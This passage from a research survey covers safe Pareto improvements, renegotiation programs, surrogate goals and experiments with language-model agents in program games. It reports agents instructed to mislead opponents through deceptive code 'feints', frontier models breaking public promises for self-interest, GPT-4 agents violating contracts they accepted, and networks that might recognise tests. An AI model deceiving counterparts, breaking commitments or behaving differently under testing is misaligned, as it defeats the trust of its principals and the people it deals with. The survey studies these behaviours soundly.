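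This works only if the model has no other clue about which game it is playing, such as a message from the counterpart. It also withholds information the model could use, such as the fact that Bobbesia's leader has never backed down. The guarantee is then only relative to how the model would play the original game from the same stripped-down input. A model that would have bargained much better with the full description could still end up worse off.

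### Renegotiation programs

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) avoids these assumptions by having programs work out what the default policies would do. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two people send AI assistants to agree on one of three meeting times. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same time.

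| What the assistants choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player thinks the other will probably submit a program that tries for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to an ultimatum. The best reply is to submit an ultimatum, so player 1's program always chooses slot 1 and player 2's always chooses slot 2. They miss the meeting and get 0 each. Each program was the best choice given its player's beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium.

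A renegotiation program puts a wrapper around such a default:

```
1  if is_renegotiation_program(counterpart_program):
2      outcome = play(my_default, counterpart_default)
3      if my_improvement(outcome) == counterpart_improvement(outcome):
4          return my_part(my_improvement(outcome))
5      return my_part(outcome)
6  return my_default(counterpart_program)
```

Line 1 checks whether the counterpart's program has the same structure as this one. If it doesn't, this program goes to line 6 and plays its default. The check examines only the form of the text, so the two programs don't run each other endlessly.

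Line 2 computes what the two defaults would do against each other. In the Scheduling Game, one would choose slot 1 and the other slot 2, so they would miss the meeting.

Line 3 applies each player's renegotiation function, a rule that maps every outcome to one that is at least as good for both players. If both rules map a missed meeting to a meeting in slot 3, the proposals match, so line 4 returns slot 3 and both players get 1 instead of 0.

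If player 2's rule had proposed slot 2, the proposals would have differed, so line 5 would have returned the original moves and both players would have got 0.

When both players use the same renegotiation function, the result is an SPI whatever their defaults are. But each player still has to choose a program that renegotiates. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that doing so leaves a player no worse off as long as counterparts do not punish renegotiation, meaning that they respond to a program that offers to renegotiate just as they would to its default alone. If the counterpart does not renegotiate, or the proposals differ, the player gets the same payoff as it would with its default alone. If the proposals match, the player does at least as well. The result also assumes that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate.

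### The Pareto meet minimum

The players could now disagree about the renegotiation function. Player 1 might propose replacing every missed meeting with one in slot 1, while player 2 proposes slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by identifying an improvement that neither player has much reason to refuse.

In the Scheduling Game, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, since neither player can gain without the other losing, and so are lotteries between them. The least that player 1 gets from any efficient outcome is 1, from slot 2, and the least that player 2 gets is also 1, from slot 1. Together, these payoffs form the Pareto meet minimum. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, player i's part of it is

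PMMᵢ = min { uᵢ(a) : a ∈ E }

In this game, it is what each player would get by conceding completely to the other. Meeting in slot 3 gives each player 1, which isn't efficient but is better for both than a missed meeting.

To reach it, the players use a second algorithm, in which each program proposes a set of acceptable improvements instead of a single one:

1. Work out what the two defaults would do.
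2. Work out which improvements each player accepts, given the other player's program.
3. If the two sets overlap, use a shared rule to choose an efficient outcome from the overlap.
4. Otherwise, play the defaults.

Players can adjust their sets to get the same result under any shared rule, so choosing the rule does not create another bargaining problem. They only have to agree on a rule, much as they have to agree on a programming language.

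Suppose the defaults would produce outcome a. Player 1 adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly the larger of u₂(a) and PMM₂, and gives player 1 at least the larger of u₁(a) and PMM₁. If a is a missed meeting, player 1 adds the lotteries between slots 1 and 3 that give player 2 a payoff of exactly 1 and player 1 a payoff from 1 to 3. Player 2 adds the outcomes that give player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 from 1 to 3. The only outcome in both sets gives both players a payoff of 1, so they meet in slot 3.

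Player 1 can safely make this offer because player 2 gets no more from it than from conceding slot 1. But if player 1 also accepted a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player on average, player 2 could hold out for the toss instead of accepting slot 1 and getting 1. Player 1 therefore has good reason to renegotiate as far as the Pareto meet minimum, but not necessarily further.

The sets need to depend on the counterpart's program. If player 1 always accepted slot 3, the shared rule might choose it even against a counterpart who would otherwise agree to something better for player 1. Conditional sets let player 1 accept slot 3 only when it would not replace a better result.

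DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about beliefs, players always weakly prefer programs that accept these additional outcomes. When both players use such programs, each gets at least its part of the Pareto meet minimum. The guarantee can't generally be higher, they show, because players may still fail to agree on anything better. It can be modest. In the Scheduling Game, it gives each player 1, while a coin toss between the two efficient slots would give each 2 on average. But in a dispute that would otherwise end in a devastating war, even the payoff from conceding everything could be a large improvement.

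### What renegotiation needs from a learned component

If a network supplies the default policy, line 2 of the renegotiation program requires the network's move. The network has to produce it within a time limit, and both programs have to use the same move. This can be ensured by fixing the network's weights, inputs and random numbers, or by recording its move in a form that neither side can change.

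The renegotiation function compares only outcomes, so nobody has to understand why a network chose its move. Whatever moves the networks return, the result is at least as good for both players as those moves would have been. This worst-case guarantee is only relative to the default. If player 1's network always concedes slot 2, player 1 gets 1, and renegotiation can't help because slot 2 is already efficient.

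The counterpart also has to verify the default move. If the owner won't let the counterpart run the network, a trusted execution environment could run both networks and release only their moves. Alternatively, each side could commit cryptographically to its network's move, and both could then reveal their moves at the same time.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study the case where players can credibly reveal their defaults. For example, a player might have planned to copy a public figure or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If all players can reveal their defaults and make a joint commitment based on them, an SPI exists whenever sensible play could lead to an inefficient outcome.

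A sealed move shows what the network chose, but not what it would have chosen without renegotiation. If the network's input includes the fact that a clash will end in slot 3, the network might issue an ultimatum that it otherwise would not have. The wrapper can leave this information out of the input, but the network may have learned during training that clashes do little harm.

### Why an agent might still refuse

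The change in the network's demands illustrates a more general objection. An SPI is by definition better than the same defaults without it, but the prospect of an SPI can change which defaults the agents choose.

The Scheduling Game shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a player thinks the counterpart will concede with probability q. Without renegotiation, insisting on its own slot gives the player 3q on average and conceding gives 1 − q, so insisting is better only if q is above one quarter. If renegotiation turns every missed meeting into slot 3, insisting gives 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q and conceding always gives 1, so insisting is better whenever q is above zero. If player 2 would have conceded without renegotiation but now insists, player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

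In the 2026 agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni suggests that agents may take part in an SPI only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. The agenda describes two ways to make this precise:

- **Participation independence** means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence** means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

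Participation independence holds automatically in the model of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, because the players choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program makes the same demand as its default. But this doesn't rule out the problem in the Scheduling Game, where both players may insist because they expect to renegotiate. Similarly, an agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, although it would have demanded only 50% had it known the counterpart would refuse.

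Foreknowledge independence excludes this behaviour. DiGiovanni considers the argument for requiring it less clear, but the requirement has a practical advantage. If the counterpart refuses the SPI, the agent's demands are no higher than they would have been without the attempt, so the attempt hasn't made conflict more likely. Meeting the requirement with a learned component probably means training it to set demands in situations where conflict does its full harm. It is not enough for the wrapper to leave the counterpart's participation out of its call to the model.

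#### The belief assumptions

An agent may also fear that a counterpart who refuses to renegotiate will bargain harder against agents who are willing to. The agenda proposes offering the fallback only to counterparts who don't bargain harder in response to that willingness. A counterpart who did so would lose the fallback it hoped to exploit.

This reply requires counterparts to respond to the details of the offer. They might instead use a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone who uses an SPI. They may worry that responding to the details would let others exploit them. An agent who expects such a rule has a reason to refuse renegotiation, so DiGiovanni plans to examine how well the results hold up without the original assumptions.

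The second algorithm, which uses sets of improvements, has a more specific flaw. With the extra outcomes, it offers the Pareto meet minimum to any counterpart that runs the same kind of algorithm, even if the offer leads that counterpart to renegotiate more aggressively. The counterpart risks little by asking for more, because it can still get the fallback. According to the agenda, the algorithm therefore needs reworking. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would probably solve the problem but has yet to confirm this formally. Until then, the proof about the Pareto meet minimum supports the algorithm only if counterparts do not respond to the offer by renegotiating more aggressively.

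#### Verifying what a program would have done

The model also assumes that agents can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. Otherwise, an agent can't tell whether its counterpart's ultimatum is a genuine default or a demand made because the counterpart expected to renegotiate. An agent can check a few lines of readable code by reading the branches that didn't run, but for a network it has to rely on tests, which the network might recognise.

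The proofs also assume simultaneous commitments, so they do not cover races to commit first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but says this needs checking more carefully.

Oesterheld also objects that an SPI may be better than the default without being better than every other option. Aliceland's parliament might prefer the safe instructions to its usual ones, but like an order to demand the desert at all costs even more. Renegotiation programs partly address this because they can wrap any default, including such an order. Whether the parliament is willing to add the wrapper still depends on how it expects Bobbesia to respond.

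### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of something the agent's owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

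Suppose a criminal demands 20 from a company and threatens to burn down its warehouse, and the company gives in 40% of the time. Carrying out the threat costs the criminal 10 and the company 50. The criminal's average payoff is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2.

The company could instead have its agent treat the deletion of a worthless file like the loss of the warehouse. If deleting the file costs the criminal 9 and the agent still gives in 40% of the time, the criminal's average payoff from threatening the file is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 9 = 2.6, so the criminal prefers to threaten the file. The company still pays 8 on average, but it no longer loses the warehouse 60% of the time, which cost it another 30.

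This works only if the agent gives in to threats against the file as often as it would to threats against the warehouse. If it gives in less often, the criminal may go back to threatening the warehouse. If it gives in more often, the company pays more. The agenda calls this property concession equivalence and allows the real threat to cost the criminal α times as much as the surrogate threat, where α is 10/9 in this example. An α above 1 gives the criminal a reason to switch, and a larger α can compensate for doubts about whether the agent will treat the two threats alike.

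The agent does not need to care about the file, because a wrapper could translate the surrogate threat into the corresponding threat against the warehouse, query the model on whether to give in, and follow its output. The model would receive the same input whether the criminal threatened the file or the warehouse. The criminal would still have to verify that the wrapper does this and that no other part of the agent can overrule it.

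DiGiovanni asks whether surrogate goals could remove the need to check what an agent would have done in other situations. If the agent has really adopted the new goal and its owner leaves the bargaining to it, counterparts might need to verify only the change of goal. For a neural network, though, verifying that change could be just as hard as predicting the network's behaviour.

Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An owner who sets the agent's demands in advance may ask for more, because the coming threats will hit only the surrogate. An agent that already has the surrogate goal has something at stake when it sets its own demands. The agenda also warns that developers could block surrogate goals by accident. For example, if they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it might be unable to adopt a surrogate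 goal in a conflict where it can't reach any humans. Developers could allow an exception for that situation.

### Commitments that others can check afterwards

The desert example requires each country to trust that the other's delegate is pursuing false payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this trust seems to require a lot of transparency about how the delegate makes decisions. They study promises that others can check afterwards from the players' actions. A court could enforce such a promise, or a player who breaks it could lose its reputation.

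In one of their examples, melting ice opens a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part or the full passage, including the other country's waters, and can make its claim by announcement or by sending its navy. Claiming the full passage alone would cause international outrage and help the other country, so it is strictly dominated. The countries are left with two ways to claim the disputed part:

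| | Announcement | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country may expect a payoff close to 5, but no outcome gives them more than 7 in total, so a fixed agreement can't satisfy both.

They can agree to play a token game instead. Each country writes "token announcement" or "token navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. The words have no effect of their own, but the countries have promised to take particular real actions after each combination. These actions turn every payoff v in the table above into 0.6v + 2:

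| | Token announcement | Token navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Token announcement** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Token navy** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

For example, if only the first country chooses "token navy", both countries claim the full passage. A public lottery then decides which country sends its navy and which makes an announcement, with a two-thirds chance that the first country sends its navy. The country that sends its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1, so the average payoffs are 5 for the first country and 2 for the second. The paper lists −5.5 for the case where both choose "token navy", but its formula gives −4. The countries can get −4 with an even lottery between both making announcements and both sending navies over the disputed part.

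The token game has the same structure as the original game, and no payoff is lower. A learned component can choose the token, and the wrapper can carry out the promised action. Observers only have to check that the players drew the lottery fairly and followed its result, so they do not need to inspect the network. The argument still assumes that the network plays both games in the same way.

A token game can't improve the Scheduling Game. Slots 1 and 2 are both efficient, so an SPI has to leave their payoffs unchanged. For player 1, these payoffs are 3 and 1. The only rescaling mv + b that preserves both leaves every payoff unchanged, including the 0 for a missed meeting. A renegotiation function can replace the missed meeting without changing any other outcome, but only if the players can reveal their defaults.

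*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) makes token games more useful by letting the players promise to destroy some of their own gains, pay each other, or make a contract with an outsider.

Destroying gains can help because a token game must preserve the structure of both players' payoffs. If the only way to help player 1 also gives player 2 too much to preserve that structure, player 2 can discard the excess. But in two-player games without an ordinary token SPI, the ability to discard gains can benefit at most one player.

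Payments can help even when no action is dominated. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9 and two swerves give each 3. If only player 2 swerves, the payoffs are 6 and 1, and if only player 1 swerves, they are 1 and 5. With payments, a token game can change each of player 1's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2 and leave player 2's unchanged. A token crash then gives player 1 −6 instead of −9. This is feasible because the total payoff never exceeds 7, the most the players can get together in the original game.

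An outsider can help even in the Scheduling Game if the players can transfer payoffs as money. The assistants play a token version of the game, but the principals always meet in slot 1, which gives them 4 in total. The principals then pay the outsider 4 minus the total payoff of the token outcome, and pay each other so that each ends up with its token payoff. If one assistant chooses slot 1 and the other chooses slot 2, the outsider gets 4 and the principals get 0 each, as if they had missed the meeting.

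The principals sell this contract to the outsider in advance. If the outsider expects a missed meeting half the time and a meeting in slot 1 or 2 otherwise, the contract is worth 2 on average. At that price, each principal gains 1 whatever the assistants do. The principals must not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making bad outcomes more likely. The outsider must not influence the game, and the assistants should not learn the price until they have played, so that it doesn't change what they expect of each other.

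To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods, and with larger average gains. The games were tables of random payoffs, so the results do not show how often real disputes allow an SPI or whether trained agents would play the new games as assumed. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because they let the players shift gains between them. The choice tended to be easier when delegates were given different payoffs, as in the desert example.

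## Experiments with learned agents that write or use commitments

The theory of program games takes the programs as given. In practice, an owner may ask a trained model to write the wrapper, judge the other side's published wrapper, and then leave the decisions to the program. A model could do one of these well and fail at another. It might write a sound pricing rule but overlook a trap in the buyer's code. Or it might write a sound rule and spot the trap, but then offer the buyer a discount in a private message that the rule doesn't cover. Most experiments so far test writing or reading, in small games with models now more than a year old.

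### Reading a strategy from its code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 Python strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds and can react to earlier moves. The model reads one strategy and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The correct answer is found by running the program.

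A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following the code. One version of the test therefore removes the comments and class names, and an obfuscated version replaces every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of the models.

| Model | Original code, direct answer | Original code, step-by-step reasoning | Obfuscated code, step-by-step reasoning |
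|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini (always reasons before answering) | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Reasoning helped every model that could answer with or without it. Without it, Mistral Small did worse than if it had always given the more common answer. Obfuscating the code had only a minor effect overall, so the better models do seem to follow its logic. Even so, the best prediction accuracy on any version was 88%.

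The models made more mistakes on programs that use random numbers. Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable. A program that defects with a probability of 5% in each round has about a 60% chance of not defecting in ten rounds. If the correct answer comes from a single run, even a perfect reader will often get such a program wrong.

SPARC measures a skill that a wrapper needs, but it classifies programs by whether they cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, while a wrapper's decision depends on whether the counterpart will cooperate with the wrapper itself. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program defects against an unconditional cooperator, so it would be classified as uncooperative, although it is an ideal counterpart for another copy of itself. The SPARC strategies also weren't written to deceive a language model, so the scores don't show how well a model would judge a program designed to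 deceive it.

### Writing programs that other programs read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs against each other. A match has ten stages. At each stage, each agent writes a Python program, and the two programs play ten rounds of a base game. Each program receives the other's text when it runs, as in Tennenholtz's model. Before writing, an agent also sees the program its opponent used in the previous stage and the results so far.

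The two base games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour, so a cooperative player leaves the other's coins alone. The Coin Game is harder to program, and good strategies for it are less likely to appear in models' training data.

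The agents received three kinds of instructions. Some only had to maximise their payoff. Cooperative agents had to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents could mislead their opponents wherever this helped, including through how their code looked. Each pairing played ten matches.

All three kinds of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents to some extent, but the losses were moderate, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o was then used to label each program's purpose. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints (code written mainly to mislead) with any frequency. GPT-4o's input also included each agent's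 written description of its strategy, which the opponent did not see. A "feint" label may therefore reflect what the agent intended, and it does not show whether the code misled the opponent.

Models can write fairly elaborate strategies. One deceptive agent wrote a program for the Coin Game that listed its own possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each, and chose the move with the best resulting score. The researchers also traced whether the text of the opponent's program affected any variable or branch in an agent's code. This measure was highest in the first stage and then dropped sharply, but GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The model mostly read the opponent's program between stages, while the programs it wrote mostly reacted to moves.

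In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat depends on the opponent's earlier moves, which a one-shot game doesn't have, so the cooperation in these matches is mostly the familiar kind that arises when players meet repeatedly. It is weak evidence that models can cooperate through conditional programs alone. A test with a single round and no earlier stages would be more informative.

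To see which kind of agent would spread in a large population, the researchers used a standard equation from evolutionary game theory:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ [ (Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx ]

Here xᵢ is the share of agents of kind i, ẋᵢ is how fast that share changes, and the matrix A holds each kind's average payoff against each other kind. The first term in the brackets is what kind i earns in the current population, and the second is the population average, so a kind's share grows when it earns more than average. In the Coin Game, pure payoff maximisers took over the population whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable.

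Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. The approximation is rough because the equation compares only three sets of instructions and omits every program that none of these agents wrote.

#### Whether the programs are sound

The matches are also limited evidence of how well language models write commitment programs, because a program's payoff measures only how it did against the opponents it met, while a sound wrapper has to keep its promise against any counterpart. Suppose a program cooperates whenever the other program's text contains the line `return "C"`. It might do well for many matches and then lose to a program that has this line in a branch that never runs. The researchers did not formally verify any of the programs, and they leave open whether language models can write code that meets machine-checkable safety proofs.

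Formal proof writing is a different kind of task, but it offers some encouraging evidence. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, a total of about 159,000 lines in about two months. Nobody has to trust those agents, since Lean's kernel checks every theorem. The researchers wrote the definitions and statements themselves, and the kernel can't check whether they express the intended claims. A model that writes a wrapper could similarly supply a proof of the wrapper's worst-case guarantee. The counterpart would then have to read the guarantee and run the checker, but could ignore how the model found the proof.

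### Writing a program for one known partner

Lin and colleagues use a language model, o4-mini, to write each agent's policy in response to the text of the other agent's policy. Their method, called programmatic iterated best response, works as follows:

1. Hold one agent's program fixed and put its text into the prompt. Ask the model to write the best program for the other agent.
2. Run the new program in a sandbox. If it crashes, give the error message to the model.
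3. Otherwise, have the two programs play several episodes, and report the states, moves and rewards.
4. Turn this feedback into written suggestions, use them to revise the prompt, and ask for a better program.
5. After a set number of revisions, hold the new program fixed and repeat the process for the first agent. At the end, return the pair of programs with the highest total reward.

Step 4 replaces the numerical gradients that usually train a neural network with "textual gradients", which are comments on what to change.

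The researchers tried this on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the Climbing Game, the best combination of actions gives each player 11, but if only one of them switches to the action from the second-best combination, both lose 30. The programs quickly reached the highest possible total in all three games, which is 22 in the Climbing Game. Reading the partner's program makes such games much easier, because the model can write a program that fits the partner's action.

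The fourth test was a foraging task on a grid, where both agents have to stand next to a food item and load it at the same time. Some episodes came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average varied a lot between revisions and fell towards the end. The method returned the programs from the sixteenth revision because they had scored best. The generated code failed to run at some steps. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not yet stable.

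The researchers present the method as a practical version of program equilibrium. But unlike Tennenholtz's programs, the finished programs do not receive the counterpart's text when they run. The researchers argue that each program still depends on the other because the model read one before writing the next. That dependence ends when the model finishes writing, so if the counterpart later changes its program, the finished program stays the same.

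This makes no difference in games with a shared payoff, where the best joint outcome is already an equilibrium of the base game. It would matter a great deal in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to any fixed program that can't read its counterpart. So if step 1 works as intended, each agent ends up with a program that defects. Step 5 might still return an earlier pair that cooperated, because it selects for the highest total payoff, but either player would gain by defecting instead.

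An agent could restore the missing dependence by submitting the language model and its prompt instead of the finished program. The counterpart would then have to read a language model, which readable policies were supposed to make unnecessary. It might be better to have the model write programs that take the counterpart's text as input, and to test them against many counterparts instead of one.

### Committing without showing any code

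Agents can also make binding agreements without reading each other at all. In Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, each agent has three learned policies. One proposes the agent's own next action, one decides whether to accept everybody's proposals as a joint plan, and one chooses an action if there is no agreement. The environment then applies a fixed rule:

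```
proposals = [agent.propose(state) for agent in agents]
if all(agent.accepts(state, proposals) for agent in agents):
    play(proposals)
else:
    play([agent.choose_action(state) for agent in agents])
```

This rule is in effect a commitment program that a trusted party runs for everyone. If all the agents accept, they carry out the plan even if their networks would now choose different actions. They don't have to publish their policies, and the conditions can't become circular, because an agent responds to proposed actions, not to other agents' conditions.

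In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under this rule. Suppose each agent proposes and accepts mutual cooperation, rejects any plan in which it alone cooperates, and defects if there is no agreement. If one agent proposes to defect, the other rejects its plan, and if it rejects the cooperative plan so that it can defect, the other defects too. Either way, both defect. But two agents that always defect and never agree are also in equilibrium, so the agents still have to learn to reach the better one.

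The training method, differentiable commitment learning, lets each agent estimate how changing its proposals would affect the others' willingness to accept them. In the centralised version, an agent computes this effect from the others' actual policies. In the decentralised version, it learns a model of those policies from experience, which is closer to the situation of agents with separate owners.

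The researchers can also add a term that penalises proposals whose joint plan is expected to leave any agent worse off than acting independently. They call this an incentive-compatible constraint, though it does not concern hiding private information. Like a renegotiation function, it pushes agents towards plans that benefit everyone, but training towards such plans does not guarantee them. Because the penalty also counts other agents' losses, an owner who cares only about their own payoff might leave it out.

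In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −2. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | What helps the agents cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable commitment learning | Voluntary joint plans | Mutual cooperation |
| Mediator without constraints | A third party trained to maximise the total payoff | Second-best result |
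| Mediator with constraints | The same, but the mediator must respect the agents' own incentives | No convergence |
| Contracts (MOCA) | Learned payments between agents | Mutual defection |
| Independent learning (IPPO) | Nothing | Mutual defection |

The decentralised version also reached cooperation, after larger swings early in training. When there was no agreement, the trained agents' probability of cooperating fell to 0, which makes the agreement worth keeping. The comparison with independent learning mainly shows the value of an enforcement rule, since the independent learners had none. The comparison with contracts is fairer, but Zhu and colleagues note that MOCA had no specially chosen set of contracts or handcrafted rules, so its failure may be weak evidence about contracts in general.

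The next experiments used longer games, including one in which two agents start at opposite ends of a row of squares. At every step, each gains 1 for every square it has moved from its start and loses 2 for every square the other has moved. The trained agents learned to stay where they started, which gives both 0. The other methods did not produce this behavior.

Another game offers no single-step deal that benefits both players. If one plays A₁ and the other A₂, the first loses 1 and the second gains 2. Any other combination gives both 0. The researchers therefore let agents commit to several steps at once. The agents learned to take turns playing A₁, so that each gained 1 over every two steps.

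In a public goods game with up to ten agents, each agent does better by letting the others contribute. Agents trained with the penalty accepted joint plans more than 99% of the time, and most of them contributed.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that their agents are robust to malicious counterparts, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma they reject a plan in which only the counterpart defects, and then defect themselves. This protects them against a crude opponent in a two-action game, but it does not show how they would fare against an opponent trained specifically to exploit them, or in a game where it is harder to tell who gains from a proposal. The agents can also propose only plain actions, not randomised plans or, as in a commitment program, plans that depend on the counterpart's commitment.

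### Whether agents do what they committed to

These experiments could not test whether agents keep their commitments, because the agents had no way to break them. In the program games, the experimenters run the submitted program and count its output as the move, and in the voluntary commitment games, the environment carries out the accepted plan. A deployed agent may be able to break its commitment by acting in some other way.

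In two other studies, agents were free to break their commitments, although neither study involved a wrapper. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* examines whether language models keep to a publicly announced action in a one-shot game when they can privately choose another. It classifies each broken promise as strategic, selfish, altruistic or sabotaging, based on its effect on the model's own payoff and on the group's welfare. It finds that frontier models readily break public promises out of self-interest. Game theory predicts this for unenforced promises, and the result suggests that a model's statement that it will follow its published program is very weak evidence that it will do so.

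*FRP-38*, an older project on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, offered contracts to agents in a game about harvesting apples. GPT-4 agents repeatedly proposed or accepted contracts that restricted harvesting nearby apples, even when these were plentiful. They then harvested the apples anyway and incurred the penalty. GPT-3 and Claude agents turned down contracts more often. GPT-4's repeated violations may mean that it was bad at predicting its own actions, although the project describes it as pro-social.

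| Experiment | What it tests | Could the agent act outside the commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner) | Reading | Models only made predictions |
| Program-writing matches (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner) | Writing and reading | No |
| Policies written for a partner (Lin and colleagues) | Writing and reading | No |
| Voluntary joint plans (Zhu and colleagues) | Proposing and accepting commitments | No, once everyone had accepted |
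| Harvesting contracts (*FRP-38*) | Accepting and keeping commitments | Yes, at the cost of a penalty |
| Public announcements (*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*) | Keeping promises | Yes |

To test directly whether an agent will get around its published wrapper, researchers could give the agent a second channel, such as email, and a reason to use it, then count how often the agent bypasses the wrapper.

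### Commitments that shut out better ones

A model that writes and keeps its commitments perfectly can still make a bad one. For example, an owner might ask a model to send a subagent into a negotiation with an irrevocable demand for 60% of a resource. If the other side does the same, the two sides end up in conflict. The model could have suggested a renegotiation program, but it may be too late to add one once the subagent is bound.

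The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tests for this kind of mistake. In the group's agenda, DiGiovanni lists the failures it plans to look for:

- A model makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), including when the user asks for one.
- It fails to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable.
- It misidentifies SPIs or their properties even after reading a definition.
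- It rejects an SPI because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives, or is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.
- It makes a high-stakes commitment without looking into such options, although it has the time and tools to do so.

The plan is to begin with simple conversations, move on to language models that negotiate through subagents, and eventually use richer simulated environments. The agenda also proposes testing whether models do better when the prompt explains SPIs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs. The update gives no failure rates and says limited staff capacity is slowing the work. The agenda's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs,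 even when given a lot of background.

Scoring these tests is difficult because refusing an SPI is sometimes reasonable, such as when the counterpart is likely to bargain harder in response. The tests therefore focus on unambiguous errors, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) roughly describes what should count as one. According to the agenda, such errors may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unclear how well results from current models will carry over to later ones. Training models to avoid these errors could also have large side effects on how they bargain in general.

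## Commitments that are unseen, late or revised

A wrapper changes what a counterpart does only if the counterpart knows about it before acting and expects it to stay in force. Economists have studied both conditions since the 1980s, starting with companies that hire managers.

### Hiring a manager to influence a rival

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 60 minus their combined output. If both owners choose their quantities at the same time, each makes 20 units and earns 20 × 20 = 400.

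Now one owner hires a manager whose pay rises with the firm's profit plus a bonus of 15 for every unit sold. The manager makes 30 units. The rival has seen the contract and cuts back to 15 units, because making more would push the profit per unit too low. The profit per unit is 60 − 45 = 15, so the first firm earns 450 and the rival earns 225. The bonus need not cost the owner anything, because the owner can lower the manager's salary by the same amount.

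John Vickers analysed contracts of this kind in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd did so in 1987 for managers whose pay depends on profit and sales. The advantage disappears if both owners use such contracts. In this example, each owner would then offer a bonus of 12, each firm would make 24 units, and each firm's profit would fall to 288. If only one owner dropped the bonus, that owner's firm would see its profit fall further, to 256.

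Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that delegation can also help both owners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each owner could pay its delegate a fixed fee if the owner gets at least 3. A delegate who expects the other to cooperate earns the fee either way, so it is willing to cooperate. If one owner instead tells its delegate to earn as much as possible, the other delegate sees this, expects a defection and can defect too. Both owners then get 1. The arrangement works only if each delegate makes the right choice when its own pay is the same either way. Kalai and colleagues describe this literature's results as partial folk theorems, which their own commitment devices extend.

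### Contracts the other side cannot see

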